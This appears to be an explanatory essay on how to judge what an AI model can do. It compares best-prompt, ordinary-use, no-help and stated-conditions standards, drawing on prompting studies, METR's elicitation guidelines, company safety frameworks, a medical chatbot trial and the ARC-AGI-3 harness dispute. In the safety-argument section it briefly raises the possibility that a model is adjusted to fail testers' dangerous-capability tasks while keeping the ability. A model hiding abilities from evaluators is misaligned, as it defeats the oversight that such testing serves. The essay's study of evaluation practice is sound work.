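# Judging what an AI model can do: how much the best possible prompt should count

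## Prompts, settings and the question of what a model can do

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. The text it starts from is the prompt, and the wording of the prompt affects how well the model does a task, sometimes greatly. A model can fail an arithmetic problem under one prompt and solve it under another. Researchers, companies and government testers therefore disagree about whether to judge a model's ability by the best prompt anybody could find, the one an ordinary user would type, or one that gives no help with the particular task.

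*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) shows how much a prompt can change a model's score. The researchers tested text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of that time, on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems that take several steps. Given only the question and a cue for the answer, the model got 17.7% right. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" after the question, the same model, without retraining, got 78.7% right. On GSM8K, another set of word problems, the same words raised the score from 10.4% to 40.7%.

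The method used two prompts. The first ended with the added sentence, and the model replied with some reasoning. The researchers then sent the question and that reasoning back with a new ending, "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the first number in the output. They also tried fifteen other sentences in place of the original. "Let's think" gave an accuracy of 57.5%, "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%, and "By using the fact that the earth is round," gave 9.3%, which is worse than adding nothing. The original sentence did best, but it didn't help on every test. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

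This no longer applies to the leading models. AI companies now train reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought (the intermediate steps before an answer) without being asked. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* advises developers to leave out "think step by step" because it is unnecessary with such models and can sometimes hinder them. Developers cannot disable reasoning in some recent models. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists no setting that turns reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra.

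### Why a new prompt changes the output of the same model

A trained model is, at bottom, a very large formula. Its input is a stretch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). Its output is a probability for every token that could come next:

P(next token | text so far; θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, the billions of numbers that training has set. Software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the formula again on the longer text. The prompt is the "text so far" when this process starts. Changing the prompt changes the probabilities but not θ, just as a fixed formula gives different values for different inputs. Fine-tuning is further training, so it does change θ.

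The same loop helps explain why five words could do so much. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. A model that has to answer at once gets only one pass through its network, and *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) cites theoretical work showing that many problems with sequential steps cannot be solved in one pass. A written-out chain of thought puts intermediate results where later passes can use them. "Let's think step by step" made the model more likely to write out its working, even though the phrase itself contains no arithmetic.

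A model's answer can also depend on chance, because software often draws the next token at random in proportion to its probability. The same prompt can therefore lead to different answers on different tries. Kojima and colleagues removed this variation by always taking the most probable token.

### What a prompt can contain, and what surrounds it

A prompt can be no longer than the model's context window, the most text the model can take into account at once. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* gives context window sizes from the low hundred thousands of tokens up to a million, depending on the model. A system prompt usually takes up part of that space. It contains standing instructions from the developer or tester, which come before the user's text and generally take priority over it.

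One of the tasks that Kojima's team used is simple enough to show what can go into the rest. The model gets four names and has to join their last letters. (text-davinci-002 managed this 0.2% of the time when asked directly and 57.6% of the time with the step-by-step sentence.) A prompt for it could contain:

- the task statement: the names, and the instruction to join their last letters
- a format: "answer in lower case, with no spaces"
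- encouragement or general advice: "think it through", "check your answer before you finish"
- examples: other sets of names with the right answers, perhaps with the working too
- a hint: "watch out for names that end in a silent letter"
- a full algorithm: read the first name, write down its last letter, go on to the next name, stop after the fourth

The prompt could also include background material, such as documents or data, though this task needs none. A prompt without worked examples is called zero-shot, and one with some is called few-shot. Examples can matter a lot. On MultiArith, text-davinci-002 scored 33.8% with eight examples that gave only the answers and 93.0% with eight that also wrote out the reasoning. Whether such examples teach the model something or draw on what it had already learned in training is a separate dispute.

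Hints and algorithms of this sort are task-specific help, meaning information useful for only one task or family of tasks. Examples usually are too. "Let's think step by step" is not, since Kojima's team used the same sentence for arithmetic, dates and coin flips. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, made a similar distinction in its guidelines for testers. If a model fails because it lacks a fact that would be worth adding to every prompt, such as the current date or a description of its tools, METR has the tester supply it. If a model fails because it lacks a hint specific to one task, METR classifies the failure as a real limitation.

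A harness is the software that sends prompts to the model, stores its memory and gives it tools, such as a web browser or a command line for running code. With a modern model, the harness may matter as much as any sentence in the prompt. The developer can also set the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before answering; GPT-6.1 Sol has five levels, from low to max. For work too long for the context window, Anthropic recommends having the model save its progress in files and resume from them.

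The number of attempts allowed can change a score considerably. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), some companies' tests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons count a question as passed if any of five tries succeeds. If a model has a 20% chance of success on each try, independently of the others, it would pass about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵).

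Readers of published results often cannot tell what the settings were. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited thousands of papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off.

### A missing skill, or a skill that did not show

Psychologists and linguists describe this difficulty using a distinction between competence and performance that goes back to Noam Chomsky's work in the 1960s. Competence is the underlying ability, and performance is what someone does with it on a given occasion. A student who knows the material may fail an exam from nerves, and one who doesn't know it may pass by cheating. Millière and Rathkopf redefine the terms for language models so that they do not depend on a human notion of knowledge. They define performance as how closely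 the system's behaviour matches a standard of success on the task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard "under ideal conditions".

The coin-flip task from 2022 shows that a score from one prompt can understate what a model can do. The model read about a coin that four people in turn either flipped or left alone, and had to report whether it still showed heads. Text-davinci-002 scored 12.8% with one cue for the answer, 53.8% with a slightly different cue ("The answer is"), and 91.4% with the step-by-step sentence. Guessing should get about half the answers right, so the 12.8% probably reflects outputs that the scoring procedure could not read as a yes or a no. A tester who fixed only that problem would have seen performance at the level of chance, and could easily have concluded that the model could not follow the coin.

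Millière and Rathkopf sort the causes of such misleading failures into several kinds. One is that the test requires something besides the skill in question. They discuss work by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank, who tested whether models register grammatical agreement in two ways. They asked the model which of two sentences is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and they also compared the probabilities the model assigned to each sentence. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, because answering the question also requires the model to make explicit judgments about grammar. Another cause is that the model has too little room to compute, like a student who fails a problem in their head but solves it with pen and paper. A third is that a network can contain a sound general method whose output is disrupted by another process inside it, as researchers have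 found in small models that learned modular addition but still carried memorised answers.

None of this means that a failing model has the skill. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a single success or failure does not settle whether a model has a capacity. It is also debated whether the distinction between competence and performance suits AI models at all. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests locating competence in the probabilities a model assigns to sentences and performance in what it writes when prompted. That works for models whose probabilities a tester can read, but it is of little use to an outside tester of GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI does not return token probabilities while reasoning is on.

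The METR guidelines offer testers with a deadline a rougher method, which divides failures by how easily someone could fix them. A failure is "spurious" if the harness cut off the instructions by mistake, or if the model refused in a way that a little fine-tuning would remove. Under the guidelines, testers should fix these failures or count the run as a success. Faulty reasoning about a tricky technical concept is a "real" failure. METR places tradeoffs between the two. For example, a model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but fixing this for one task may hurt its performance on another. METR described the scheme as informed guesswork from experience and had not tested whether failures really fall into these groups. Still, it gives testers a practical way to approach the question of hidden ability, by estimating how much work it would take to fix a failure.

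### Elicitation and the four standards

Elicitation is the deliberate effort to get a model's best performance on a task through prompts, a better harness or further training. The British AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the aim as uncovering the full range of what people can use a model to achieve. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a tester measured and the score that better elicitation would give. Testers have only the measured score, so they can estimate only a lower bound on the gap. For a tester who measured 17.7% on MultiArith in 2022, the gap was at least 61 percentage points, but nobody could have known that until someone tried adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.

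How much effort to put into closing the gap depends on what the result is for. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, as the Future of Life Institute summarises it, companies that sign must use elicitation methods that match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the context in which the companies expect people to use it. These two requirements can call for very different amounts of effort. The definition of competence raises the same problem, because it refers to ideal conditions and someone has to decide whether those include a page of hints or a complete algorithm.

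So the question is which prompt, with which surroundings, should settle whether a model can do a task. Four answers are in circulation:

- On the best-prompt standard, a model can do whatever it does under the best prompt anyone could find.
- On the ordinary-use standard, it can do what it does for typical users in the product they actually use.
- On the no-help standard, it can do what it does without task-specific help from people.
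- On the stated-conditions standard, there is no single verdict, only performance under stated prompts, budgets and helpers.

These standards give very different scores for text-davinci-002 on MultiArith. Under the best-prompt standard, the score is at least 93.0%, which the model reached with eight worked examples. The no-help standard excludes those examples but presumably allows the step-by-step sentence, which gives 78.7%. What ordinary users got would depend on what they typed, which Kojima and colleagues did not study; for people who entered the bare question, the nearest available figure is 17.7%. Someone who holds the stated-conditions standard would report all three scores, each with its prompt, without choosing among them.

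## The case for judging a model by its best prompt

The best-prompt standard goes back to the summer of 2020, when OpenAI gave a limited group of people access to GPT-3, a model trained only to continue text. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), the software engineer Kevin Lacker reported that it handled ordinary questions well, answering that a giraffe has two eyes and a spider has eight. But it also answered that the sun has one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. Lacker concluded that GPT-3 didn't quite know how to object that a question was nonsense.

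All of these questions followed the same opening text, a default recommended by OpenAI that contained five sensible questions with confident factual answers. After such a text, the most likely continuation is another confident answer, whatever the question. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI wrote a different opening, which described a conversation with "a brilliant AI" that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, and gave two nonsense questions as examples. With that prompt, the same model could flag nonsense. Lacker linked to Cammarata's prompt in the original post and warned that GPT-3's behaviour could change drastically with the prompt.

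Cammarata had tried only a few prompts and thought this one might have been lucky, so Arram Sabeti tested the idea further in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* (2020). With more examples in the prompt, GPT-3 flagged 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. Five of the seven sensible questions it got wrong were about information it could not have had, such as Larry Page's email password.

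The prompt also caused some mistakes. GPT-3 at first dismissed a question about how a hard drive works, apparently because both of the prompt's questions beginning with "how" were nonsense. Adding two sensible "how" questions to the prompt fixed this. Sabeti then rewrote the prompt's nonsense examples as eight similar but sensible questions, and GPT-3 wrongly dismissed six of them, including "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" The totals above exclude these eight questions.

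Ernest Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that prompts of this kind separated ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense. Davis's version also let the model answer "I don't know". GPT-3 still replied "yo be real" when asked whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand. Davis judged its performance better than chance on a very small sample, but "certainly not reliable".

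A reader raised a deeper problem in the comments on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* (2022), a blog post that defended a similar prompt. Such a prompt announces that some of the questions will be nonsense. Suppose a model normally gives a question a 1 in 10,000 chance of being nonsense, and a 1 in 3 chance after the announcement (both figures are the commenter's guesses). To reach 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, the model needs evidence that favours nonsense by a factor of about 40,000 without the announcement, but only 8 with it. A crude clue, such as two words that seldom appear together, might be enough to supply the factor of 8.

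This is a good reason to doubt that GPT-3 could have noticed nonsense without a warning. But the prompt did not tell the model which of the new questions were nonsense, so its weights must have encoded some way to tell them apart, at least roughly. When OpenAI released ChatGPT later in 2022, another commenter reported that it handled a list of test questions without any such prompt. ChatGPT had been trained further, so this doesn't show what GPT-3 could do, but it does show that a "failure of language models" from 2020 lasted about two years.

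### Gwern's principle

A writer on AI who publishes as Gwern Branwen drew a general rule from cases like these. "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence," Gwern (2020) wrote on Twitter that July. (Sampling means having the model generate text.) Gwern had eventually found a prompt and settings that worked in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 seemed to fail.

The rule rests on the fact that a tester needs only one example to show that some prompt gets a model to do a task, but would have to cover every text that fits in the context window to show that no prompt does. GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 51,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10⁴⁷ different prompts of just ten tokens. Nearly all of those are gibberish, but nobody could try more than a tiny share of the sensible ones.

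In a longer essay, Gwern compared careless testing to giving an IQ test to a child who is afraid of the psychologist. A child can easily do badly on such a test for reasons unrelated to intelligence, but will rarely do well by accident. Anyone who reports that a model can't do something should therefore first try several strategies, check the sampling settings, and read the failed outputs for signs of what went wrong. Gwern blamed most of GPT-3's errors on a short context window, poor prompts, randomness in sampling, and the division of text into tokens, which can hide a word's spelling from the model.

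Early results from GPT-3 gave evidence for judging a model by its best prompt. On Word in Context, a benchmark on the meanings of words, GPT-3 scored below chance in OpenAI's own paper and, by Gwern's account, above 70% with better prompts. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis collected questions that GPT-3 seemed to fail when they tested it through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game built on the model. When Douglas Summers-Stay gave the failed questions to GPT-3 directly, it solved half of them.

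Gwern did not treat every failure as the tester's fault. In one experiment, Gwern gave GPT-3 more and more examples of a parity problem, in which the answer depends on whether a count is odd or even. The probabilities of the two possible answers stayed at almost exactly 50:50, so the model showed no sign of learning the task. That result is much better evidence that the model can't do the task than one wrong answer would be, though it doesn't prove that no prompt would work.

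### The safety argument

Gwern mostly wanted to find out what GPT-3 could write. People who test models for dangerous abilities have a further reason to look for the best prompt: somebody else may find it after the model is released.

Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 gets a model to produce working instructions for a weapon. A tester who tries 100 prompts has about a 1% chance of finding one that works. If 100,000 users then try one prompt each, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. These figures assume that the tries are independent and that users are no better at prompting than testers, but real attackers can copy from one another. METR argues that even if nobody can steal or retrain a model, it is hard to put an upper bound on what clever prompts and tools might achieve, and users of a popular model will try many approaches. Active elicitation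 also makes it harder for a developer to adjust a model to fail outside testers' particular tasks while keeping most of the ability, a possibility that METR says may worry those testers.

Prompting methods also improve after release, while the weights stay the same. Kojima's team published the prompt "Let's think step by step" when OpenAI's customers were already using GPT-3 models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, describes any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in use and misuse. The problem is worst for models whose weights are public, since a developer can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

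The remaining step is about costs. Let p be the probability that a model has the dangerous ability, H the harm to expect if the developer wrongly assumes that it doesn't, and C the cost of precautions. If the precautions would prevent the harm, they are worth taking when

pH > C, or p > C/H

If the harm is 1,000 times the cost of the precautions, a 0.1% chance of it is enough to justify them. The harm can be very large. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The precautions may cost fairly little at first. In a 2024 protocol for testing autonomous abilities, METR recommended very conservative thresholds, partly because the right response to crossing one will often be to pause and run better tests before paying for expensive safeguards.

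OpenAI reasoned this way in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI alerted the public without waiting for proof that Astra could do this.

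The argument from consequences is about how to act under uncertainty. A 0.1% chance that a model can help build a weapon may justify precautions, but it does not mean that the model can. The argument also depends on the stakes. An accounting firm that overestimates a model may lose more than one that underestimates it, so the firm has no similar reason to judge the model by a prompt that its staff would never write.

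### How METR scores failures

METR's guidelines adopt most of the safety argument but don't give credit for every prompt that works. A tester first uses a set of practice tasks to improve the prompts and the harness, and perhaps to fine-tune the model. The tester then runs the model on a separate test set and sorts the remaining failures into three kinds.

| Kind of failure | Example | How the tester scores it |
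|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model submits an answer without checking it, although it has plenty of tokens left | Fix the problem and rerun the task, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model struggles to use information from earlier in a long task | Try in good faith to fix such failures on the practice tasks, then let any on the test set stand |
| Tradeoff | The browsing tool misreads certain websites, each of which needs its own fix | Either treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the practice tasks and let any later failures stand |

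The line between spurious and real failures is partly a matter of judgment, but METR gives some tests. A bad habit counts as spurious if an attentive person with no special expertise could spot and correct it, and if the errors mostly go in the same direction. For example, a model that always assumes tasks are easier than they are has a habit that a little training could probably remove. If a model sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens an approach will take, METR counts the failure as real.

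METR's most important distinction for the dispute over prompts concerns task-specific hints. If a model fails only because it lacked such a hint, METR counts the failure as real, even if a one-line hint from the tester would have let it succeed. So METR, a leading organisation among those that favour heavy elicitation, still doesn't accept the best-prompt standard in its pure form.

The rule makes sense because METR designed the guidelines mainly for testing general autonomous abilities, and a model that needs a person to supply the key step is not doing the task on its own. The rule makes less sense when the concern is an expert attacker who already knows the key step and wants help with the rest. Withholding the hint could then make the model look safer than it is.

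Cammarata's instruction to flag nonsense isn't tied to any one question, so a tester could put it before all of them, which suggests that GPT-3's original failure was spurious. But Sabeti's version also made GPT-3 dismiss sensible questions about Hawaii and piano lessons, so the instruction looks more like a tradeoff between catching nonsense and answering real questions.

### What companies and the EU require

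METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found some form of elicitation in seven of twelve AI companies' safety policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The policies differ a good deal in how much they specify.

OpenAI's framework is the most explicit of the three about the attacker. Its tests are meant to approximate the full ability the adversary in a given scenario could get from the model. OpenAI therefore commits to using the most capable settings, the best available harness and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, which may have to be a separate version. If the company plans to release the weights, it should also test with fine-tuning, because attackers could fine-tune the model too. The framework does not specify how many prompts or weeks of work this takes, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an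 outside commentary, points out that it omits the details of the capability tests.

Anthropic has moved from specific rules to general ones. Its early policy had testers use 1% of compute for elicitation. In October 2024 it replaced this with a requirement to match the efforts it expected from potential adversaries, reasoning that specific methods go out of date. It admitted at the same time that some of its earlier tests had lacked basic techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting or taking the best of several answers, but it considered the risk of a serious underestimate low.

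The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and contains no rule about how hard the company must try to elicit a model's abilities. Anthropic promises "significant effort" in investigating the case that its models are dangerous, for example through capability tests, and says it will publish the results in risk reports every three to six months. It describes its tiered system for evaluating abilities in a separate document, written to comply with a California law. Under the policy itself, outsiders have no fixed standard of elicitation to hold the company to and must judge its effort from each report.

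Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts by identifying levels of ability at which a model could pose severe risks. Google DeepMind (2025) describes its core tests as early warnings and applies safeguards before a model reaches those levels. This approach needs good elicitation because a test that misses much of a model's ability would give the warning too late.

According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the European Union's code of practice ties elicitation to both likely attackers and expected use. Matching the attackers amounts to judging a model by the best prompt that people with their skill could write. Matching expected use means that if customers will run a model with a browser and a command line, testing it with a bare prompt would not be enough.

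### How much effort is enough

One objection is that "best" has no natural limit. A critic can always ask the tester to try one more prompt, and a prompt of unlimited length could contain the answer. A tester who took the standard literally could never conclude that a model lacks an ability, and a company could never use a model's failure on a test to show that it was safe to release.

The usual reply is to match the effort of the users or attackers of concern. In its protocol, METR judges the effort by whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's performance on the test. The word "predictably" matters because, as METR's guidelines explain, another team that tried 100 strategies might find one that produced a large gain within a week. METR does not expect the original testers to rule that out. They only have to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the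 results dramatically. METR suggests checking such declarations afterwards by having another team try.

METR also limited the work in the protocol so that a small team could complete it in about a month on a few million dollars. For each task, the model gets a computing budget of at least twice the cost of paying a person to do it.

Testers can account for the best prompt without finding it. They can measure what a model does with moderate effort, then add a margin for what others might achieve later. METR expresses a model's score as a time horizon, based on how long the tasks it can do would take a person. The tester raises this score to allow for, say, several more months of elicitation, and compares the result with a safety threshold. For 2024 models, METR considered one hour a very conservative limit on the measured horizon, below which it judged the risk of catastrophe to be small.

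If testers match the attacker, which prompt counts as "best" depends on who the attacker is. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerns help for novices with a basic technical background who want to make known weapons, while a model can reach the "Critical" threshold by enabling an expert to develop a new one. A prompt that only a trained virologist could write is good evidence of what the model can do for experts but weak evidence of what it can do for novices, unless somebody posts it online where novices can copy it. Testers who worry about novices therefore have to guess which expert prompts will spread.

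## The case for judging a model as people ordinarily use it

The ordinary-use standard judges a model by what typical users get from it. A tester who worries about novices can give the model to some of them and see what they can do with it, instead of guessing which expert prompts will spread. Similarly, a hospital thinking of recommending a chatbot to patients needs to know what patients will learn from it. A specialist might get excellent diagnoses from the same model by writing a page of careful instructions, but patients won't write such detailed prompts.

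### Chatbots alone and chatbots with users

The best-known evidence for this view is a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) reported it in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, later published in *Nature Medicine*. Doctors wrote ten short scenarios, each describing a person's symptoms and medical history. For two of these, each participant chose a level of care, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

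The researchers randomly assigned the participants to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot based on a 2024 model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth, the control group, used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in at most 44.2%. The control group did no worse at choosing the level of care and named a relevant condition more often, in 47.0% of cases.

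The transcripts help explain the drop from 95% to about a third. Some users left out symptoms that mattered, so the chatbot had less information than when it received the whole scenario. A relevant condition still came up in roughly two thirds of the conversations. Users named one in no more than 34.5% of cases, so at most about half of those who had seen a relevant condition put one in their answer. Chatbots also listed wrong conditions alongside the right ones, and users had to choose between them.

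Small differences in wording also changed the chatbot's advice. When two participants described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, it told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

By the best-prompt standard, the trial shows that the models had the ability and the people failed to use it, since pasting in the full scenario was enough. But it also shows that the direct test was an easier task. A doctor who sees a patient doesn't get a complete written case either, and the direct test didn't measure the doctor's skill at asking about what the patient has left out and making the important diagnosis stand out from the unlikely ones.

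Bean's team tried using another language model to play the patient, as a cheaper substitute for human participants. The simulated patients did better than the real people, so a developer who relied on them would have overestimated how well people do with the model.

The trial is limited as evidence about today's chatbots because the participants weren't ill and were working from a script, and the models are more than two years old. Newer models may be better at asking questions. These limits matter less for the trial's comparison of the two ways of testing, because both used the same models.

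A later laboratory trial found something similar. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (February 2026) had 153 novices attempt practical biology tasks, some with help from AI models and some with only the internet. Access to the models made no significant difference to whether people completed the core tasks. The result doesn't rule out a modest benefit, and the models date from mid-2025.

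This kind of trial is more direct evidence of what novices could do with a dangerous model than a written exam that the model takes alone. But it is weak evidence about rare successes, and the safety argument for the best-prompt standard is mostly about the few people who could achieve them. If one novice in a thousand could do something dangerous with a model's help, a trial that gave the model to 75 novices would have about a 7% chance of including at least one such person (1 − 0.999⁷⁵).

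### Which default?

People who want to test a model "as it comes" usually mean with its default settings. But a model can have at least three sets of defaults:

- the tester's default, meaning the harness that an evaluator uses for every model
- the programming interface's default, which is what a developer gets by sending requests to the model without changing any options
- the product's default, which is what someone gets in an app such as ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent

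Even Bean's trial didn't quite test the third of these, because its participants used a chat window made for the study rather than the companies' own apps. A 2026 dispute over a set of puzzle games showed how much the defaults can differ.

The games, called ARC-AGI-3, come from ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation. They are two-dimensional puzzles without instructions, so the player has to make moves to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. A model receives each screen as text. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed, so a model gets less credit for winning in more actions.

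GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, scored only 7.8% on the games that ARC Prize keeps for official tests. This puzzled OpenAI because the model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed and solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to two features of the official harness.

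The first was that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Suppose that on move 40 the model works out that a certain button rotates a bridge, and plans to rotate it twice and then cross. On move 41 it can still see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not its reasoning. Unless the notes record what the button does, the model has to work that out again before it can continue with the plan. OpenAI instead kept the reasoning in the conversation, so the model could read it before each move. The model then spent less time reasoning per move and followed more coherent strategies.

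The second feature was rolling truncation, which means the harness deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A screen in these games can be 64 by 64 cells, or about 4,100 characters, so about 40 such screens would fill the space. After that, the model began to lose its record of the early moves, when a player tends to learn what the controls do. It also spent most of the game with a nearly full context window, which can make a model perform slightly worse.

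OpenAI replaced this with compaction, in which the software summarises a long conversation and the model continues from the summary. The model loses some detail, but a rule it learned on the third move can still be available on the three-hundredth. Compaction matters more once the reasoning stays in the conversation, because it takes up space too.

With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average person in ARC Prize's own tests would have scored 48%. Neither change gave the model any information about the games, and its weights stayed the same.

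OpenAI defends its own settings by appealing to ordinary use. It trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction, and both are on in ChatGPT and Codex. It therefore recommends comparing models on tests with those settings, as the best match to real use. OpenAI gains from this advice. Its new score of 38.3% let it claim a lead over Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had set the official record of 30.2% a few days earlier, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). That comparison was unsound, because OpenAI's score came from the public games and the official record did not. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored nearly twice as high on the public games as on the official ones in the same kind of harness.

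OpenAI's older programming interface, Chat Completions, also differs from its newer one, the Responses API. The newer one retains reasoning automatically when a developer passes along the identifier of the previous response, and it offers compaction as an option. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* described the point in dispute as whether ARC Prize had used an older style of interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. If it had, a harness meant to treat all models alike would have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

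François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted this. In the statement that The Decoder reported, he ruled out harnesses that are built to solve the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less even, but found this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

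### One model, two harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model decides which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own tools for managing context, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the official games, by how much reasoning effort the testers asked for:

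| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

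With the Provider Adapter, effort made little difference to the score. All six scores are within about three points of each other, and differences that small may be chance, since ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* is to use a single run. With the Standard harness, the score at maximum effort was more than three times the score at low effort. This may be because a model that loses its reasoning after each move can partly make up for it by thinking harder on every move and writing better notes.

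Astra's notes were compact. One of them read "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, the player's position, what the player is carrying and the direction the player is facing. Good notes like this can replace some of the lost reasoning, but the model has to predict what it will need later.

In the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort (the "none" row) as with low effort, which doesn't fit the simple explanation. Customers also have no listed way to turn Astra's reasoning off, so the "none" row may not describe anything they can get.

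The choice of harness also affects the comparison with people. ARC Prize's human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96.0% of levels when run with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort. The headline finding that Astra is more efficient than people at these games therefore comes from the harness that retains reasoning.

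ARC Prize now reports both scores, with labels, and treats neither as the true one. In its view, the Standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under the Standard harness. It still gives the model no strategy in either case, because it wants people and models to face the same test.

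The gap has persisted in newer models. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported the Standard scores as of early December, and ARC Prize's *Results* has the higher ones:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The entry for Claude Fable 5.2 is uncertain because ARC Prize's list of results doesn't name the harness. The score is far above the model's Standard result, so it presumably comes from the Provider Adapter. If so, which model is ahead depends on the harness, since Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the Standard harness and trails it by about 2 in the Provider Adapter. Someone choosing between the two for work in the companies' own products would learn more from the Provider Adapter comparison, though both scores there are so close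 to the maximum that they can't differ by much.

Mixing scores from the two columns can be badly misleading. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model's score as 99.9%, and many people compared this with the 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the older model's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on that harness. TNW had made the same mistake in its coverage of the launch. The change of harness accounted for 37 points of the apparent 92-point gain.

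TNW concluded that an assembled system had scored 99.9%, whereas the product on sale is a model. That is true for developers, who buy access to a model through the programming interface and have to assemble the rest, although the features they need are documented and open to everyone. But ChatGPT subscribers buy the assembled system, so by the ordinary-use standard the higher score is closer to what they get.

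It still isn't a test of the product, because ARC Prize doesn't normally let models run code, while models in Codex routinely can. Codex might therefore do better than the bare model with the Provider Adapter, at least on games where the bare model still has room to improve.

Other harnesses go well beyond anything an ordinary user has. TNW reported that Nvidia built one that let Claude Opus 5, which has an official score of 30.2%, clear every level. That result would count in full on the best-prompt standard, if "prompt" includes the surrounding software, but it counts for nothing on the ordinary-use standard until people commonly use such a harness.

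Judging a model by ordinary use can lower or raise the estimate of what it can do. Participants in Bean's medical trial got much less from the models than a direct test suggested. But ChatGPT and Codex users probably had a more capable GPT-5.6 Sol than its official score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games suggested, because the products kept the reasoning that the test discarded.

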